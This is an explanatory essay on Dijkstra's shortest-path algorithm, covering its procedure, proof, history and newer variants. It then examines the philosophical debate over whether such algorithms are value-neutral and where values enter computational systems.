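# Are algorithms such as Dijkstra's shortest-path method value-neutral, and where do values enter a computational pipeline?

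## What does Dijkstra's algorithm compute, and how?

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to the others. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised it in 1956 and published it in 1959, and it remains a staple of undergraduate computer science. Programmers use it and its relatives for car navigation, internet routing, robot motion planning and many other tasks. It is also an example in a debate about whether algorithms are value-neutral, meaning roughly that they favour no person or aim over another. Some computer scientists hold that a procedure like this one is value-neutral, while others deny that any algorithm is. The example suits both sides because the procedure is short, fully specified and proven correct, so nobody needs to dispute what it does, though people do disagree about what the word "algorithm" covers.

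### Graphs, weights and the problem

In computer science, a graph is a network of points, called vertices, joined by links, called edges. In a weighted graph, every edge has a number, called its edge weight. *Shortest Paths*, a textbook chapter from the University of Illinois, gives the example of a drive from Champaign, Illinois, to Columbus, Ohio, where cities are vertices, roads are edges and driving times are weights. Driving times can differ by direction, and the chapter mentions a speed trap that caught only eastbound traffic. In that case each edge has an arrow and the graph is directed. Weights can also be kilometres, euros or any other quantity that makes sense to add up along a route.

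A path is a sequence of vertices in which each vertex has an edge to the next, and its length is the sum of the weights of those edges. The shortest path is the one with the lowest total weight. If the weights are travel times in minutes, it is the fastest path, however many kilometres it covers.

The single-source shortest-path problem is to find a shortest path, and its length, from one starting vertex of a weighted graph, the source, to each other vertex. Dijkstra (1959), in *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs*, posed the problem of finding the path of least total length between two given nodes, which is usually what a driver needs. The method in that paper finds shortest paths to other vertices along the way, nearest first, until it reaches the destination, so the same procedure can solve both problems.

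Only finitely many routes without detours connect two places, so one of them must be shortest. But there can be too many to list. Schrijver (2012), in *On the History of the Shortest Path Problem*, quotes Richard Bellman, who judged in 1958 that enumeration was already impossible for around 20 cities with a direct road between every pair. A faster method is possible because every initial stretch of a shortest path is itself a shortest path, which Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses*, call the subpath optimality property. If the shortest route from Rotterdam to Groningen passes through Zwolle, its first part must be a shortest route from Rotterdam to Zwolle. Otherwise, replacing that part with a shorter one would shorten the whole trip. An algorithm can therefore build long shortest paths from shorter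 ones and ignore almost all other routes.

### The procedure, step by step

For every vertex v the algorithm keeps a tentative distance, d(v), which is the length of the best path to v found so far. It also keeps a note of the vertex that comes just before v on that path. At the start the source has distance 0 and every other vertex has distance infinity, because no path to it has turned up yet. Two steps then repeat:

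1. Among the unsettled vertices, pick the one with the smallest tentative distance. Call it u, and settle it: its distance will not change again.
2. Relax each edge that leaves u. For an edge from u to v with weight w(u, v), compute d(u) + w(u, v). If this sum is smaller than d(v), it becomes the new d(v), and u becomes the vertex noted before v.

The algorithm stops when it has settled every reachable vertex, or once it has settled the destination if the user wants only one. Following the notes backwards from a destination gives the route to it.

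Suppose a driver wants to get from S to T by one of three routes, through A, B or C. The edges have these travel times in minutes, the same in both directions: S-A 6, A-T 6, S-B 5, B-T 6, S-C 7 and C-T 7. Each row of the table shows the tentative distances after the algorithm settles the vertex on the left and relaxes its edges.

| Vertex settled | d(S) | d(A) | d(B) | d(C) | d(T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
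| (start) | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| S | 0 | 6 | 5 | 7 | ∞ |
| B | 0 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| A | 0 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| T | 0 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

Settling S gives A, B and C tentative travel times of 6, 5 and 7 minutes. The algorithm settles B next because it is nearest, and the edge from B to T gives a route of 5 + 6 = 11 minutes. It then settles A, but the route to T through A takes 12 minutes, so T stays at 11. It settles C next, and the route through C takes 14 minutes. T is then the only vertex left, and the algorithm returns S-B-T at 11 minutes.

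d(T) reaches its final value in the third row of the table, but the algorithm does not settle T until the last row. It has to wait because in the third row A and C are both closer to S than T is, and either might have a quick link to T. If A-T had taken 4 minutes, d(T) would have dropped to 10 when the algorithm settled A.

### Why a settled distance is final

The step that needs justifying is the promise that a settled distance never changes. Sedgewick and Wayne (2025), in *Shortest Paths*, a set of lecture slides, prove it by induction. Assume that every vertex settled so far has its true distance, and that the algorithm is about to settle v. Take any rival path from the source to v. It starts at a settled vertex and ends at an unsettled one, so somewhere it must cross over, along an edge from a settled vertex x to an unsettled vertex y. Up to that crossing the rival path has length at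 least d(x) + w(x, y). The algorithm relaxed this very edge when it settled x, so d(y) is no greater than that sum. And it has just picked v ahead of y, so d(v) is no greater than d(y). Put together:

d(v) ≤ d(y) ≤ d(x) + w(x, y) ≤ length of the rival path

No other path to v is shorter than the one already found. The last inequality depends on nonnegative edge weights, since otherwise the part of the path from y to v could reduce the total length.

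In the example, the algorithm settles B at 5 minutes because any other route to B must begin with S-A or S-C, which alone take 6 and 7 minutes. If we add a one-way edge from A to B with weight −3, the path S-A-B has length 3. But the algorithm has already settled B at 5 by the time it reaches A, so it returns 11 for T instead of the correct 9.

Travel times are never negative, so route planning meets the condition, though Dijkstra's algorithm needs a further condition if travel times change during the trip. Weights can be negative when they represent money and some steps earn a profit. The Bellman–Ford algorithm handles such cases by relaxing every edge in repeated rounds instead of settling vertices one at a time. It is slower, and it works as long as no cycle in the graph has a negative total weight.

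### A demonstration for the ARMAC

Dijkstra described how he invented the algorithm in a 2001 interview, published after his death as *An Interview With Edsger W. Dijkstra* (Frana and Misa, 2010). In 1956 the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, where he worked as a programmer, was inaugurating a computer called the ARMAC and needed something to show visitors. An earlier machine, the ARRA, had been so unreliable that the only safe demonstration was to have it generate random numbers, but the ARMAC allowed a more ambitious one. Dijkstra wanted a problem and answer that people without mathematics could understand, and he chose finding the shortest route between two Dutch cities. He worked out the method in about 20 minutes on a café terrace, without pencil and paper.

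Dijkstra used a somewhat reduced road map of the Netherlands and selected 64 cities on it "so that in the coding six bits would suffice to identify a city". Six bits (binary digits) have 2⁶ = 64 combinations.

Dijkstra's short memoir *From my Life* (1993) gives the same occasion and café, so his account had not changed in the nearly eight years before the interview. A course page from Pomona College traces the algorithm to the design of telecommunication systems, but neither of his accounts supports this. Dijkstra was in no hurry to publish, since methods of this kind did not yet count as respectable mathematics. Schrijver points to a 1957 report in which seven researchers at the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland, working for the US Army, also gave a rough description of an equivalent method.

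### Five things that "the algorithm" can mean

A driver who complains that "the algorithm" sent the car down a narrow lane could mean any of five things, and the ARMAC demonstration already included all five.

One is the problem, which specifies what counts as an answer but not how to find it. Somebody at the navigation company decided that the app should look for the route with the least total travel time.

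An algorithm is distinct from the problem it solves, since many algorithms can solve the same problem. Given non-negative weights, Bellman–Ford returns the same distances as Dijkstra's algorithm, and so do much newer methods developed for speed. With any of them, the driver in the example would still go through B and need 11 minutes. Researchers who ask whether Dijkstra's algorithm is "optimal" are asking about its running time, not its routes. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Establish the Best Way to Traverse a Graph* (2024) reported a proof that one version is as fast as any method can be at listing the vertices in order of distance, on every network layout, assuming the worst possible weights. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gave a method that finds only the distances and beats Dijkstra's time bound on sparse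 graphs, meaning those with few edges per vertex.

The rules take the map and the weights as given. In 1956 these were 64 cities and the roads between them; in the example they are five vertices and six numbers. Whoever draws up the graph has to decide what counts as a connection, as the Pomona College page puts it. If the weights are in kilometres instead of minutes, the same rules may return a different route.

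The program is the version of the rules that runs on a machine, and it has properties that the rules lack. Dijkstra's program identified cities by six-bit codes, so it could handle no more than 64, although his algorithm works for any finite number. The Java program in Sedgewick and Wayne's slides stores distances with limited precision, so long sums can pick up rounding errors. The programmer also has to choose a data structure for finding the nearest unsettled vertex. Sedgewick and Wayne rate the Fibonacci heap as the best in theory but probably not worth implementing. Bellenguez and colleagues note that commercial route planners generally compute some paths between selected vertices in advance to speed up later searches.

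The service in use comes last, meaning an app such as Waze together with its live traffic reports, screen, company and drivers. The service also feeds back into the weights, since more users mean better traffic data.

People who speak loosely of "algorithms" may mean any of these five. Janowicz (2023), in *Philosophical Foundations of GeoAI*, a chapter on AI in geography, complains that people use "model", "system", "AI" and "algorithm" interchangeably. One example is people who discuss whether algorithms are neutral by pointing to biases in the selection of training data. The chapter separates basic algorithms from what people do with them, and the definitions here follow that distinction. In the narrow sense, an algorithm is a finite set of well-defined rules for solving a stated problem, apart from any data, product or use. An algorithmic system is an algorithm together with its data,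 settings, interface and the organisation that runs it.

Three kinds of human decision turn an algorithm into such a system. A design choice is a decision about which problem to pose, which algorithm to use or how to combine components, such as choosing to minimise minutes or picking Dijkstra's algorithm over Bellman–Ford. Parameterisation means supplying the numbers that an algorithm works with, such as the 6 on the edge S-A, whether by hand, by sensor or by training on data. Deployment means putting a system to use among particular people, at a particular scale, as when a company releases an app to a city's commuters. The boundaries are not perfectly sharp, since leaving a farm track off the map could count as a design choice if one sees it as shaping the problem, or as parameterisation if one sees it as filling in the data.

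### Deterministic and exact

Dijkstra's algorithm is deterministic and exact, two properties that are easily confused. It is deterministic because it gives the same output every time for the same input, provided there is a fixed rule for choosing between tied routes. It is exact because, as the proof above shows, it always finds a true optimum of the stated problem. A method without such a guarantee is a heuristic. The popular A* algorithm uses a "heuristic" in a different sense, an estimate of the remaining distance that steers the search towards the destination, and is still exact as long as the estimate meets certain conditions.

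A deterministic method can still give the wrong answer. In the example, the rule "always take the quickest edge to somewhere new" happens to find the quickest route, S-B-T. If B-T takes 10 minutes instead of 6, following the rule still leads through B on every run and takes 15 minutes, while the route through A takes 12.

An algorithm can also use random numbers and still return exact distances whenever it finishes. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) presents such an algorithm for undirected graphs. The algorithm's running time varies from run to run, and in principle a run might never end, though the probability of that is zero.

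Both properties belong to the algorithm's rules, and the machine that runs them can undermine both. When Dijkstra's colleagues planned their next computer, the X1, with a real-time interrupt (a signal that breaks into a running program at an unpredictable moment), he resisted the idea for about three months. He feared a machine that was, as he wrote in *From my Life*, "to all intents and purposes nondeterministic", and errors that nobody could reproduce. A navigation service's answers change routinely, usually because its input has changed. Two drivers who request the same trip ten minutes apart may get different roads because new traffic reports have changed the weights. This is consistent with determinism, which guarantees the same route only when the input is the same.

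## What is the argument that such an algorithm is value-neutral?

Krzysztof Janowicz, a geoinformatics researcher at the University of Vienna, makes the argument briefly in *Philosophical Foundations of GeoAI*, where he asks whether GeoAI, which is AI that builds in ideas about space and place, is neutral. He starts with queues and stacks, which are simpler than Dijkstra's algorithm. In a queue, whoever arrives first is served first, whether at a fuel station or a bank. In a stack, the last item added is the first removed, whether the items are books or plates. Programmers can use each rule in such different settings because they ignore every other difference between them. Janowicz reasons that if these rules are neutral, any lack of neutrality must enter later, for example when people combine the rules or select them for a particular task.

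He then turns to shortest paths and ends with a question: "So what about Dijkstra's algorithm would be non-neutral?" Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. On the same graph, Dijkstra's algorithm returns the same result as other exact shortest-path algorithms.
2. The same algorithm works on street networks, on the internet and on many other networks.
3. If someone runs it again on unchanged data, it returns the same path.
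4. If the algorithm were non-neutral, there would be a difference somewhere: between its results and those of other methods, between one kind of network and another, or between one run and the next.
5. So the algorithm is neutral, and any non-neutrality in a system that uses it must enter later.

Janowicz states the first three steps. He leaves the fourth unsaid, though the conclusion does not follow without it.

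Dijkstra's algorithm is greedy, meaning that at each step it takes the option that looks best, which is the nearest unsettled vertex. This only affects the order of the work, since methods that proceed in a different order arrive at the same distances. It therefore doesn't bias the results towards nearby places.

The conclusion still allows values to enter elsewhere. Janowicz separates the basic algorithm from its parameterisation, its deployment, the design choices around it and its role in larger workflows. At a parcel company, for example, a scheduling program might use the computed travel times to decide how many parcels each driver must deliver. A driver with an impossible schedule could blame that program, or the travel times, without finding fault with Dijkstra's algorithm.

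"Elsewhere" would be a safer word than "later", because someone usually decides to look for the fastest route before choosing an algorithm.

Janowicz cites his July 2022 conversation with the geographer Renée Sieber for the question about shortest paths. Jeremy Crampton hosted the conversation, and a geography journal published it that November as *GeoAI, counter-AI, and human geography* (Sieber, Janowicz and Crampton, 2022). It covered much more than algorithms, including what Sieber calls "counter-AI" and the legacy of critical GIS, a movement of geographers who questioned the assumptions behind digital mapping. Janowicz expected exciting developments from GeoAI, and both speakers urged caution about bias, data representation and opaque algorithms.

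### Why exact algorithms agree

The shortest distance between two places is a property of the graph, so every exact algorithm has to return the same one. Recent algorithms find it very differently from Dijkstra's. Dijkstra's algorithm repeatedly selects the nearest vertex on its frontier, the set of unsettled vertices that already have a finite tentative distance. In effect it sorts the vertices by distance, which takes time. The algorithm in *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* avoids a full sort by shrinking the frontier. It first relaxes edges outwards from the frontier for k rounds, as in Bellman–Ford. This gives the correct distance to every vertex in the current distance range whose shortest path from the frontier has few enough edges. The shortest paths to the remaining vertices in the range pass through a few frontier vertices, each the root of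 a tree of at least k vertices. The algorithm only needs to continue from these roots, and it repeats the process on progressively narrower distance ranges.

Duan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*, replaced the Bellman–Ford rounds with short local searches like Dijkstra's, which saves more time. They also showed that Dijkstra's algorithm and the two newer ones fit a single scheme: find some vertices whose distances are already correct, or make them correct, then relax the edges that leave them, update the frontier, and repeat until it is empty. The three differ in how they find those vertices, but all of them use edge weights only by adding them and comparing the sums.

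The table compares these algorithms with the randomised one by Gholami and Hajiaghayi. The running times are for sparse graphs with n vertices and show how the time grows with n, ignoring constant factors.

| Algorithm | Works on | Uses random numbers | Running time grows like | Must list vertices in order of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's, with a Fibonacci heap | any graph | no | n log n | yes |
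| *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* | any graph | no | n (log n)^(2/3) | no |
| Duan and colleagues | any graph | no | n √(log n · log log n) | no |
| Gholami and Hajiaghayi | undirected graphs | yes | n log log log n, on average | no |

All four need nonnegative weights and return the same distances. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) and *Improved Bounds for Directed SSSP in Sparse and Intermediate-Density Graphs* (2026) give further methods for the same problem.

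The last column of the table shows a limit to the equivalence. Dijkstra's algorithm produces the order of the vertices by distance as a by-product, and the newer methods save time by not producing it. Haeupler and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Optimality of Dijkstra via Beyond-Worst-Case Heaps*, treat finding that order as a separate problem, the "distance order problem". Whether algorithms are equivalent always depends on the problem someone has stated, so algorithms that are interchangeable for someone who wants distances may not be for someone who wants a ranking of places from nearest to farthest.

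Exact algorithms agree because they all minimise the same sum, which weakens the argument that they are value-neutral. If preferring the route with the least total weight were biased, every algorithm in the table would share the fault, and comparing their outputs could not reveal it. Their agreement shows that choosing Dijkstra's algorithm over another exact algorithm doesn't change the distances, but it doesn't show that the problem they solve is neutral.

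### The exceptions

Janowicz sets aside heuristics, nondeterministic algorithms, degenerate cases, and problems with precision and parallel computing. Heuristics are the most serious exception because two of them can return different routes for the same trip, and neither route has to be the best. Anyone who picks a heuristic is therefore also picking among answers. The exclusion of nondeterministic algorithms is probably too broad, since some, such as Gholami and Hajiaghayi's, are exact.

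Ties are the simplest degenerate case. If the edge A-T in the earlier example takes 5 minutes instead of 6, the routes through A and B both take 11 minutes. Dijkstra's algorithm, as described above, settles B first and records the route through B. When it gets to A, it finds another 11-minute route, which is no improvement, so it keeps the route through B. Duan and colleagues instead break ties by the number of edges, and then by the numbers that identify the vertices. If A has a lower number than B, their rule picks the route through A. Both answers are correct, and exact algorithms still agree on the 11 minutes. But people who live along the two roads may care which one the cars take, and under the second rule that depends on how a programmer numbered the vertices.

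Rounding can create such ties or reverse a very close result. When processors work in parallel, which of two tied routes the program records may depend on which processor finishes first, so the route can change from one run to the next.

Janowicz's list omits a complication that arises with live traffic. In an example from Bellenguez and colleagues, a driver leaves S at minute 0 and travels to F by way of V. The direct road reaches V at minute 1, and a detour through U reaches it at minute 2. The last road, from V to F, takes 10 minutes if the driver enters it before minute 2, but only 1 minute from then on. Dijkstra's algorithm keeps only the earliest arrival at V, so it predicts arrival at F at minute 11, although the detour gets the driver there at minute 3. The algorithm is exact if every road is "first in, first out", meaning that a car that enters the road earlier also leaves it earlier.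 Bellenguez and colleagues call roads that break this rule quite unusual.

Apart from heuristics, the exceptions are narrow. They matter most for the claim that the algorithm returns the same *path* as other exact methods. It is safer to claim that it returns the same *distance*.

### Hill's two senses of "algorithm"

Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In a May 2018 blog post for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, Hill criticised the habit of crediting programs with judgement and will. Some readers raised the claim that technology is not value-neutral. Hill replied in a follow-up post that "algorithm" has two senses, which contradict each other on value-neutrality.

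Hill distinguishes two senses of "algorithm". The "i-algorithm", which computer scientists study, is an "imperative structure", a set of instructions that is deterministic and independent of context. The "j-algorithm" is the one in the news, a mysterious judge that turns down loan applications and parole requests. When computer scientists hear that an algorithm is political, they silently switch to the second sense to keep the conversation going. Hill agrees that many j-algorithms are biased. But a j-algorithm combines an i-algorithm with data or a decision tree, and Hill locates the trouble in what surrounds the i-algorithm, which is as "innocent of prejudice as your can opener". People choose the features and the data, program the ranking, decide on the deployment, and label and interpret the results. Hill also thinks that confusing the two senses does harm, partly because it gives excuses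 to the people who build and buy these systems.

The j-algorithm is close to what the previous section called an algorithmic system, so Hill and Janowicz draw the line in nearly the same place, but for different reasons. Janowicz points to how Dijkstra's algorithm behaves, while Hill relies on what kind of thing an algorithm is. In Hill's argument, an algorithm, like a can opener, has no opinions, however badly it works. This makes the argument harder to refute, because no odd result from an algorithm could show that it holds a prejudice. It also makes the conclusion weaker, because a tool with no opinions can still be harder for some people to use, as a can opener designed for right-handed people is for left-handed people.

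The boundary of the i-algorithm is also less clear than the two labels suggest. Hill counts "the programmed ranking" among the things people decide, but a ranking rule is a finite set of well-defined instructions, so it could be an i-algorithm by Hill's description. If it doesn't count because somebody chose it, then no algorithm that anyone uses counts either.

### Critics who call algorithms non-neutral

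Some critics accept most of the premises and still reject the conclusion. In *Busted internet myth*, Spielkamp (2019), who directs AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that examines automated decision-making, grants that algorithms put all inputs through the same instructions and have no intentions. "This is true, but obviously beside the point," he writes. A program that filters hate speech needs criteria for what counts as hate speech. People with particular intentions wrote those criteria, and nobody would call them neutral. Spielkamp concludes that the algorithm that applies them is not neutral either.

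This objection is stronger against a hate-speech filter than against Dijkstra's algorithm, because the filter's instructions may contain a contested definition of hate speech. The only comparable term in a shortest-path algorithm is "shortest", which has an exact mathematical meaning and does not specify what the weights represent.

Bellenguez and colleagues teach computer science and operations research (the use of mathematics to support decisions) in France. They open their paper for fellow teachers with two shortest-path algorithms, Dijkstra's and Bellman–Ford. "These algorithms are not 'morally' neutral," they write, because besides efficiency the algorithms bring changes that may significantly affect society and the environment.

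Bellenguez and colleagues also have a reason that does not depend on effects. They cite in a footnote the view that scientists must sometimes suspend their value judgements to look at facts without bias. They answer that operations research exists to act on the world, not merely to contemplate it, so the objectives in what it develops are never value-free. For the same reason, they want students to question the notion of optimisation itself. They also warn teachers against replacing one set of questionable values with another and presenting it as better.

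### What the two sides still disagree about

Much of the conflict arises because the two sides are talking about different things. Janowicz and Hill call a set of rules neutral. Bellenguez and colleagues' case study is about a navigation app like Waze, which uses live traffic data, and students have to consider its operator, its advertisers, public authorities and local residents. When Bellenguez and colleagues write that "the algorithm" suggests roads not intended for through traffic, they are describing the rules together with a map that includes those roads and weights that make them attractive. They themselves say, when discussing environmental effects, that massive use and the pursuit of innovation go beyond "the strictly algorithmic dimension".

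They also don't dispute the mathematics. They prove when Dijkstra's algorithm is correct and teach students to check the proof's conditions. Janowicz readily calls finished systems biased and lists many decisions by which developers can make them so. He extends the argument that the parts are neutral to neural networks, but concedes that it is not conclusive there. Each side could probably accept most of what the other says about its own subject.

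They would still disagree about the objective. Bellenguez and colleagues count it as part of what they are judging, while Janowicz treats selecting an algorithm for a task as a separate step. There is some reason to include the objective, because Dijkstra's algorithm can't be separated from the aim of finding a least sum, which is all that its proof of correctness covers. But this aim becomes "get drivers there quickly" only when somebody enters minutes as weights. With prices as weights, the same algorithm finds the cheapest route. Most of the objective that Bellenguez and colleagues worry about therefore comes from the choice of problem and weights.

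The other disagreement is about whether an algorithm's effects count against its neutrality. If they do, addition is not neutral either, since every route planner uses it. Bellenguez and colleagues might accept this, because they hold that technical tools are never neutral. The word "neutral" would then no longer distinguish Dijkstra's algorithm from a program written to reject loan applicants from one part of town.

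If the argument leaves out effects, it also applies to a rifle, which works the same way whoever fires it and serves hunters and sport shooters as well as soldiers. Janowicz opens his discussion of neutrality with the slogan that guns don't kill, people do, though he does not endorse it. Someone who thinks that Dijkstra's algorithm is neutral and a rifle is not needs a reason other than consistency and breadth of use. One possible reason is that people design a rifle to shoot a living target, whereas finding the smallest sum of some numbers affects no one until somebody decides what the numbers represent.

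## What could "neutral" mean, and which meanings does the algorithm satisfy?

Anyone who wants to call Dijkstra's algorithm neutral and a rifle non-neutral has to say what "neutral" means. Computer scientists, philosophers and designers use the word in at least five senses. Dijkstra's algorithm is neutral in most of them, though sometimes only because the sense is easy to satisfy.

### The output does not depend on who runs it

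In one simple sense, a procedure is neutral if its output does not depend on who runs it. Janowicz's point about repeated runs in *Philosophical Foundations of GeoAI* suggests this meaning.

A deterministic program can still treat users differently. For example, a web shop's program can take the phone model as an input and charge more to people with expensive phones. Dijkstra's algorithm has no input for facts about the user, so with a fixed rule for breaking ties, a mayor and a courier who enter the same data get the same routes.

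The algorithm is therefore neutral in this sense, but so is a program that rejects every loan application from one part of town, since it gives the same answer whichever clerk runs it. Neutrality in this sense depends only on whether the result varies with the clerk, not on how the program treats applicants. A stricter property is relabelling invariance, which means that renaming the inputs changes only the names in the output.

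### No outside value affects the result

Phillips-Brown (2024), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, calls a system neutral only if no external value, meaning a consideration outside the system's aim, plays a role in how it delivers its results. Suppose an agency is legally required to distribute vaccines so as to save the most lives, but withholds them from provinces that a rival party governs. The agency is not neutral, because party loyalty is not part of that aim. The definition generalises one from the philosophy of science, where the question is whether anything besides the pursuit of truth may guide research. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, brings the same debate to machine learning.

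Phillips-Brown argues that search engines can't meet this condition if their aim is to rank pages by relevance. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form, and also covers forest fires and the little-known Hurricane Hortense. Another explains only briefly how hurricanes form, and also covers tornadoes and Hurricane Katrina. The first page has more information about hurricanes themselves, while the second covers a better-known hurricane and a kind of disaster more similar to hurricanes. These are all dimensions of relevance, but the idea of relevance doesn't determine how much each should count. The search engine still has to rank one page above the other, so some other value has to determine the order.

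A searcher's purpose can help determine how to rank the results, but it does not always settle the ranking. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton answered that the money was there. Someone with the priest's interests who typed in the same question would want pages about Sutton's motives, while a would-be robber would want pages about the takings. Phillips-Brown grants that some purposes may fix the ranking completely. But a child who is just curious about hurricanes has no purpose that determines how to weigh popularity against detail.

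Picking a weighting at random doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a newspaper can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. No lottery can give every candidate an equal chance and also give the two parties equal chances. If the newspaper draws lots among the candidates, the Republicans have a four-in-six chance of the interview. If it draws lots between the parties first, and then among the chosen party's candidates, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican has one in eight.

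The weakest premise is probably that some things with several dimensions are incomparable, meaning that neither is more relevant than the other and they aren't equally relevant either. Phillips-Brown assumes this, and notes that most people accept it but some philosophers do not.

### Why "shortest" settles the answer

The length of a path is a single number, so any two paths can be compared by length. We can therefore order the three routes in the earlier example without using another value.

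Pages would also have a definite order if somebody supplied a formula for relevance, and routes stop having one when two things matter. Suppose the route through B is a minute faster than the route through A but has a €2 toll, while A is free. Before Dijkstra's algorithm can choose between them, somebody has to convert minutes and euros into one edge weight. If they value a minute at less than €2, the algorithm chooses A. A search engine weighs the dimensions of relevance while it ranks pages, whereas in route planning somebody does the weighing before the algorithm starts.

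The answer therefore depends on which aim is meant. Phillips-Brown allows for this by distinguishing a system's stated aim, its intended aim and others, such as one that the law requires. If the aim is to find the path with the least total weight, Dijkstra's algorithm meets the condition. If the aim is to find the best route for a driver, an app that uses the algorithm fails it for the same reason a search engine does.

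Ties complicate the favourable verdict. When two routes tie, the aim doesn't determine which one to return, so something else must. Drawing lots raises the newspaper's problem again. Suppose three routes tie, two through one village and one through another. An even draw among the routes sends two-thirds of the drivers through the first village, while an even draw between the villages sends half through each.

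The cost of computing is an external value too. In one of Phillips-Brown's examples, a search company gives popularity less weight because that takes less computing power, which changes the ranking. A navigation company that prefers Dijkstra's algorithm to Bellman–Ford because it is faster also wants to save money, but its customers get the same distances from either algorithm.

External values can override a system's aim or complement it. They override the aim if they make the result worse by that aim's standard. For example, in 2017 the EU fined Google €2.42 billion for ranking its own shopping service above rivals that deserved a higher place. External values complement the aim if they only settle what it leaves open. Overriding is avoidable, but complementing often is not. When it is not, Phillips-Brown thinks people should object to particular complementary values rather than to the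 presence of any. Dijkstra's algorithm is exact, so external values cannot override its aim, and they can complement it only when routes tie for shortest.

An earlier draft of *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown 2023) used the names "other-values bias" and "failing-on-its-own-terms bias". Search engines once relied heavily on counting the links to a page, which made them underrate the relevance of pages with minority voices. This is failing-on-its-own-terms bias, because relevance is the search engine's own standard. Dijkstra's algorithm can't fail in this way as long as no edge weight is negative. A heuristic can, for instance if it regularly overlooks fast roads in one district.

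A system can be neutral in this sense and still do harm. In December 2016, Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a neo-Nazi page denying that it did. Phillips-Brown calls this the correct result for a search engine that aims only at relevance, because a false answer is as relevant to a question as a true one. The fault was in aiming only at relevance. Similarly, if the fastest route goes past a school, Dijkstra's algorithm is right to return it, and an objection to that route has to be an objection to minimising travel time.

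### Designers with different values would design it the same way

A test from work on the ethics of medical imaging concerns designers instead of aims. By this test, an algorithm contains a value judgement if, other things being equal, designers with different values would have a rational reason to design it differently or to choose a different algorithm for the same problem.

Suppose a program estimates how much blood a heart holds from a magnetic resonance scan, in which blood looks lighter than muscle. It counts the pixels lighter than some threshold. Because the image is noisy and the border between blood and muscle is blurred, no threshold is simply correct. A lower threshold counts more pixels as blood and gives a larger volume, which can change the diagnosis in borderline cases. A doctor may prefer some false alarms to a missed disease, whereas a scientist collecting data may prefer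 to miss a few cases, so each has a good reason to want a different threshold.

Proponents of the test accept that some algorithms contain no value judgement, such as one that puts words in alphabetical order, because a list of words has only one correct alphabetical order. Dijkstra's algorithm passes for much the same reason. Two designers may disagree about cars in cities, but if both have to find the path with the least total weight on the same graph, they can disagree only about how to break ties. An output such as "go through B" is advice for someone who wants to arrive as early as possible, and designers can work out that advice without sharing the wish.

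The words "or to choose a different algorithm" cause some difficulty. An environmentalist might want the shortest-path algorithm that uses the least electricity, and someone who values public scrutiny might want the one that is easiest to check. If such reasons count, alphabetical sorting also fails the test, because sorting methods differ in speed and simplicity too. The test distinguishes between algorithms only if "other things being equal" excludes these differences, so that only reasons about the output count.

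The result also depends on what designers leave to users. If the imaging program lets the doctor enter the threshold, designers with different values can write the same program. Proponents of the test recommend this wherever it is practical. Dijkstra's algorithm already passes the test this way, because every number that people might argue about is part of its input, and somebody else has to choose the weights.

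### No unfair discrimination

Even alphabetical order can treat people unfairly. Stinson (2022) points out in *Fuck the Algorithm* that it is a fair way to form queues at a conference desk, but if people receive something scarce in alphabetical order, it favours "the Aaron Abrahams of the world" over the Zara Zhangs.

Stinson builds on "Bias in Computer Systems", an influential 1996 article by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguish statistical bias, which implies no moral judgement, from bias that matters morally, which is systematic and unfair discrimination. By their definition, a system discriminates unfairly if it denies people a good or an opportunity, or gives them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

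Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguish three sources of such bias:

- Preexisting bias is present in society, or in the people who design a system, independently of the system and usually before it exists.
- Technical bias has more varied causes, such as a screen too small to show every option, or an algorithm that does not suit the context in which people use it.
- Emergent bias appears in use, when users have different abilities, needs or values from those the designers expected. One example is giving written instructions to people who can't read.

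The categories overlap. Stinson's example is Street Bump, an app that detected bumps during car rides and reported them to the people who allocate road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so more reports came from them. One could call the bias preexisting because the inequality was already there, technical because the app needed certain phones, or emergent because the designers had misjudged who would use it.

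Dijkstra's algorithm produces a list of distances, which neither benefits nor burdens anyone until somebody acts on it. In the narrow sense of "algorithm", it is therefore free of morally significant bias, just as a multiplication table is. People who dismiss talk of biased algorithms as a category mistake have this narrow sense in mind, and Stinson agrees with them about pure logic and mathematics.

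But Stinson uses "algorithm" in an intermediate sense, for a set of rules together with a specific task. In that sense, Dijkstra's algorithm for routing lorries through a city might be unfair even if Dijkstra's algorithm for routing a robot across an empty warehouse is not. The engineering standard that Stinson cites doesn't settle which sense is right, because it defines an algorithm both as rules "for the solution of a problem", which fits the narrow sense, and as operations "for performing a specific task", which fits Stinson's better.

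### No values in the artefact

Philosophers of technology usually discuss neutrality using bridges, knives and guns as examples. Joseph Pitt defends the value-neutrality thesis, that technological artefacts do not have or contain values. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument from two premises: artefacts can non-trivially embody values only if people can identify those values in them empirically, and people cannot identify them this way.

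Pitt's main target is an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner argued in 1980 that the planner Robert Moses deliberately made the overpasses above the Long Island parkways too low for buses, to keep Black people who relied on public transport away from the beaches. Some scholars dispute this history. Pitt objects that a drawing of an overpass shows its height, but the height is just a number, like the depth of the roadbed, and nothing on the drawing marks it as racist.

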